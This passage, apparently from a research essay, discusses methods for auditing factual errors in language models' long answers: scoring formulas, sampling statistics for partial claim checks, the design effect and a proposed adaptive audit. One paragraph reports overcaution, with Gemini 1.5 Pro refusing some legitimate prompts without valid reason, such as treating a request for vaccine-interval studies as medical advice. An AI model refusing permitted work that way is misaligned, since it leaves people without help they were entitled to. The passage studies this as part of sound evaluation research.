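F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of relevance. With a small λ and μ at zero, precision rose from 45.0% to 74.5% and the average number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 38.3, but the judge preferred the new answers only 36.9% of the time. With relevance in place of detail, precision was 68.1%, and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time.

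An auditor could record relevance in the same way and list evasive answers separately, along with refusals. Refusals are also worth checking, because a model may refuse without a valid reason. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost 10% of FactBench's Hard prompts, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues judged about a quarter of its refusals to be unjustified. For example, the model treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccines as a request for medical advice.

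### Adapting ProbeLLM to long answers

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues argue that ProbeLLM identifies failures more reliably because it uses only questions with a known answer, so the judge just has to check whether the model's answer agrees with it. They suggest that a calibrated judge could handle open-ended questions, but they haven't tested this.

The search formula would need only a small change for long answers. E(v) currently counts the failed questions on a branch. It could instead add up the answers' error rates, each between 0 and 1, so that E(v)/N(v) becomes the average error rate on the branch.

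The exploration bonus would then need rescaling, because error rates in long answers vary much less than scores of 0 or 1. Suppose branch A has an average error rate of 15% after ten visits, and branch B has 5% after two. With β at 0.5, B scores 0.61 and A scores 0.40, because B has a larger bonus. With β at 0.1, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.16. Using raw error counts would cause the opposite problem, since an average of six errors per answer would outweigh almost any bonus.

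Long answers also give the verifier more chances to reject a true claim, so the auditor should recheck a contradicted claim before following it up.

A long answer also gives the auditor a choice of what to follow up. Suppose an essay about a war gives the wrong date for a treaty. The auditor can ask for the date alone, in a new conversation so that the essay can't influence the reply. If the target gets it wrong again, the auditor can explore the gap in its knowledge with short questions, which use less of the budget than more essays would. If it gets the date right, the next test should be another essay with similar demands.

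Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with 100 of FACTORY's hard prompts. They replaced each prompt with simpler ones, about two on average, about the people, places and organisations it named. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more precise on the simpler prompts but still had difficulty with them. This suggests that the models lacked some of the basic facts and that the detailed prompts were harder still.

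### What a partial check can miss

After the target answers, the auditor must decide how many claims in the answer to check. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) ask how much we learn when a text passes a partial check.

Suppose an answer has n claims, k of them wrong, and the auditor checks b claims at random. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b claims from n, all equally likely. The check misses every error only if all b claims come from the n − k correct ones, and there are C(n − k, b) ways for that to happen. Therefore

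P(miss every error) = C(n − k, b) / C(n, b)

With three errors and 20 checks, it is easier to work this out from the claims left unchecked. In a 30-claim answer, the auditor leaves out ten, and all three errors must be among them:

(10/30) × (9/29) × (8/28) ≈ 0.03, or 3%

In a 100-claim answer, it leaves out 80:

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) ≈ 0.51, or 51%

The same 20 checks are thus quite thorough for the shorter answer but miss everything in the longer one about half the time.

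Bańka and Chudziak then calculate how likely a text is to be free of errors, given that it passed. If p is the share of texts without errors and q is the chance that a flawed text passes, Bayes' rule gives

predictive value of a pass = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If half of the texts have no errors and the rest have three each, an auditor who checks 20 claims in a text and finds no errors can be 97% sure that a 30-claim text has none, but only 66% sure for a 100-claim text. If the flawed texts have two errors each instead, being 80% sure takes 5 checks for a 10-claim text and 40 for an 80-claim text. Being 90% sure takes 7 and 53 checks, respectively.

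Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on sets of claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVEROUS and FEVER. When each set had two errors and five of its claims were checked, the share of FEVEROUS sets that passed rose from 22% for sets of ten claims to 88% for sets of 80. The results match the formula closely, but this was almost guaranteed because a program chose the claims at random and the dataset's own labels served as a perfect verifier. They leave model-written texts, imperfect verifiers and errors that cluster to future work.

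Clustering of errors within a text doesn't change the formula as long as the auditor picks claims at random. But it matters if the auditor checks only one paragraph to save time, because all the errors may be in another.

An adaptive audit needs to find errors and estimate how common they are. It rarely needs to show that a particular answer has none. The length of a text hardly affects how many claims an auditor must check to estimate its error rate. Twenty random claims from a 100-claim answer give about as precise an estimate as 20 from a 1,000-claim report.

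### Checking the riskiest or most important claims first

Random checks are inefficient if the auditor has some idea which claims are wrong. *FaStfact* (2025) first has a language model assess the claims without searching, and looks for evidence only when the model isn't confident. *EAVer* (2026) similarly chooses whether to give a verdict immediately or search first. It also groups related claims and reuses the evidence it finds.

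The verifier's model may have learned the same falsehood as the target, in which case it will confidently accept the claim. EAVer reports a "false support rate" alongside its general scores. An auditor should pay particular attention to these false acceptances because the verifier never searches for evidence on those claims.

A few random checks can measure how often a quick first pass misses errors. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, three of them wrong, and the auditor can run 20 searches. The first pass marks 15 claims as doubtful, including two of the errors. Checking all 15 finds both errors, whereas 20 random checks would find only 0.6 on average. The auditor can spend the other five searches on random claims from the remaining 85. These have only a 6% chance of catching the third error, but over many answers they show how often the first pass misses one. To estimate the error rate,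 the auditor counts each of the five as 17 claims, because together they represent all 85.

A claim's importance is another reason to check it. *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual scores, which count every claim equally, tend to change little when key information is wrong or missing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses omissions by weighting the reference facts, so that leaving out a central fact lowers recall more. Suppose the reference list for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen has ten facts, with a weight of 10 for the risk of bleeding and 1 for each of the others. An answer that omits only the risk of bleeding has an ordinary recall of 90% but a weighted recall of 9/19, or 47%.

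For DeepFact, Huang and colleagues set a quota for each of five levels of importance and favoured claims that an automatic checker doubted. An auditor who records each claim's chance of selection can later reweight the results.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add ease of correction. They rank whole answers by

review value = risk of being wrong × ease of correction × seriousness / cost of review

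One test had 720 answers based on financial reports and scientific claims, half of them with deliberate errors, and a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking answers by risk alone caught about 142 wrong answers, and ranking them by review value, which also accounts for ease of correction, caught 144. The available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors caught by review value, compared with 43 for risk alone. This advantage is partly built into the test, because the type of error largely determines both the ease-of-correction score and whether the error counts as correctable.

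Ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In one run, it reached none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because these are hard to correct. An audit aims to find what a target gets wrong, whether or not the errors are easy to fix, so an auditor should leave out ease of correction and rank claims by risk and seriousness.

### Why 1,000 claims can be worth only 208

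Suppose an auditor checks 20 claims in each of 50 answers, for a total of 1,000. If the target knows some subjects much better than others, claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. The twentieth claim from one answer then adds less information than the first claim from a new one. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with the design effect. For m claims per answer and a correlation of ρ between them,

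design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of claims = claims checked / design effect

With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 claims carry as much information about the error rate as 208 independent ones. If 10% of claims are wrong, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, instead of 0.9 if all 1,000 were independent. Spreading the same 1,000 checks over more answers reduces the standard error considerably.

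| Answers | Claims checked per answer | Design effect | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Checking more claims in the original 50 answers would add little, because even an unlimited number would give no more precision than 250 independent claims (50/0.2).

One claim per answer isn't necessarily the best choice, because each new answer also costs something to generate and split into claims. If a new answer costs as much as r checks, the most efficient number of claims per answer is

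m = √(r × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With r = 5 and ρ = 0.2, this gives about 4.5 claims per answer, close to the five that Fan and colleagues checked for HALLUHARD. If evidence is reused, as in EAVer, checking further claims from the same answer takes less work, so the best number of claims per answer rises.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption. The weak correlation that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-4o's biographies suggests a much lower value, but mixing easy and hard subjects raises it. For example, the made-up model that resembled SLAQ's results has a correlation of 0.17. An auditor can avoid guessing by resampling whole answers, rather than single claims, to calculate the margin of error.

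An adaptive search adds another source of correlation, because the follow-ups to one failure are about related subjects. Ten answers from the same branch of the search are more like one large cluster than ten independent answers.

### An adaptive long-form audit, step by step

No published audit seems to combine all these parts. An audit that did could work as follows:

1. The auditor draws a random sample of real users' prompts to measure the error rate. It starts the search from a separate set, spread over many subjects and levels of popularity. People remove prompts that are unanswerable or ask for opinions. FactBench, LongWiki and FACTORY have each tested part of this step.
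2. The target answers, and the auditor records refusals and evasive answers separately. Researchers have tested automatic checks for both.
3. An extractor splits each answer into claims, keeps their conditions attached and merges duplicates. VeriFact and several other systems have tested this.
4. The auditor picks about five random claims from each answer, plus a few more that look especially risky or important. Fan and colleagues have tested the small fixed number, and Huang and colleagues used risk and importance to choose claims for DeepFact. Nobody seems to have used this combination to guide a search.
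5. A verifier labels each claim supported, contradicted or undecided, and rechecks the contradicted ones against independent sources. Three-way labels are well tested, and Zhou and colleagues rechecked false claims in AgenticFinBench.
6. The auditor gives each answer a score based on the share of random claims that the evidence contradicts. FactBench used a related score to choose prompts, but using one to steer a search is only a proposal.
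7. The auditor asks about each contradicted claim alone, then writes the next long prompt. SEA and ProbeLLM have tested this kind of search with short questions. For long answers, it is untested.
8. The auditor groups the contradicted claims into suspected failure modes and writes new prompts for each one. Every model under comparison gets the same new prompts. ProbeLLM has tested the grouping on short answers, but the final comparison is only a proposal.

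With 1,000 checks, the auditor might use 400 on the random sample, 500 on the search and 100 on the new prompts in step 8. At five claims per answer, the random sample covers 80 answers. With a within-answer correlation of 0.2, its 400 claims give about as much precision as 222 independent ones, so an error rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The search covers 100 answers, which is enough to follow a few weaknesses but not to find everything the target gets wrong.

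Developers already have the user conversations that step 1 needs. But the factual errors that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 come from conversations users had flagged, not from a search guided by the new model's errors.

Steps 6 and 7 most need testing. A researcher could run the search twice with the same number of checks, showing the auditor the earlier verdicts in only one of the runs. Li and colleagues did this with accuracies instead of verdicts in AutoBencher. The better search would find more failure modes that reappear on new prompts.
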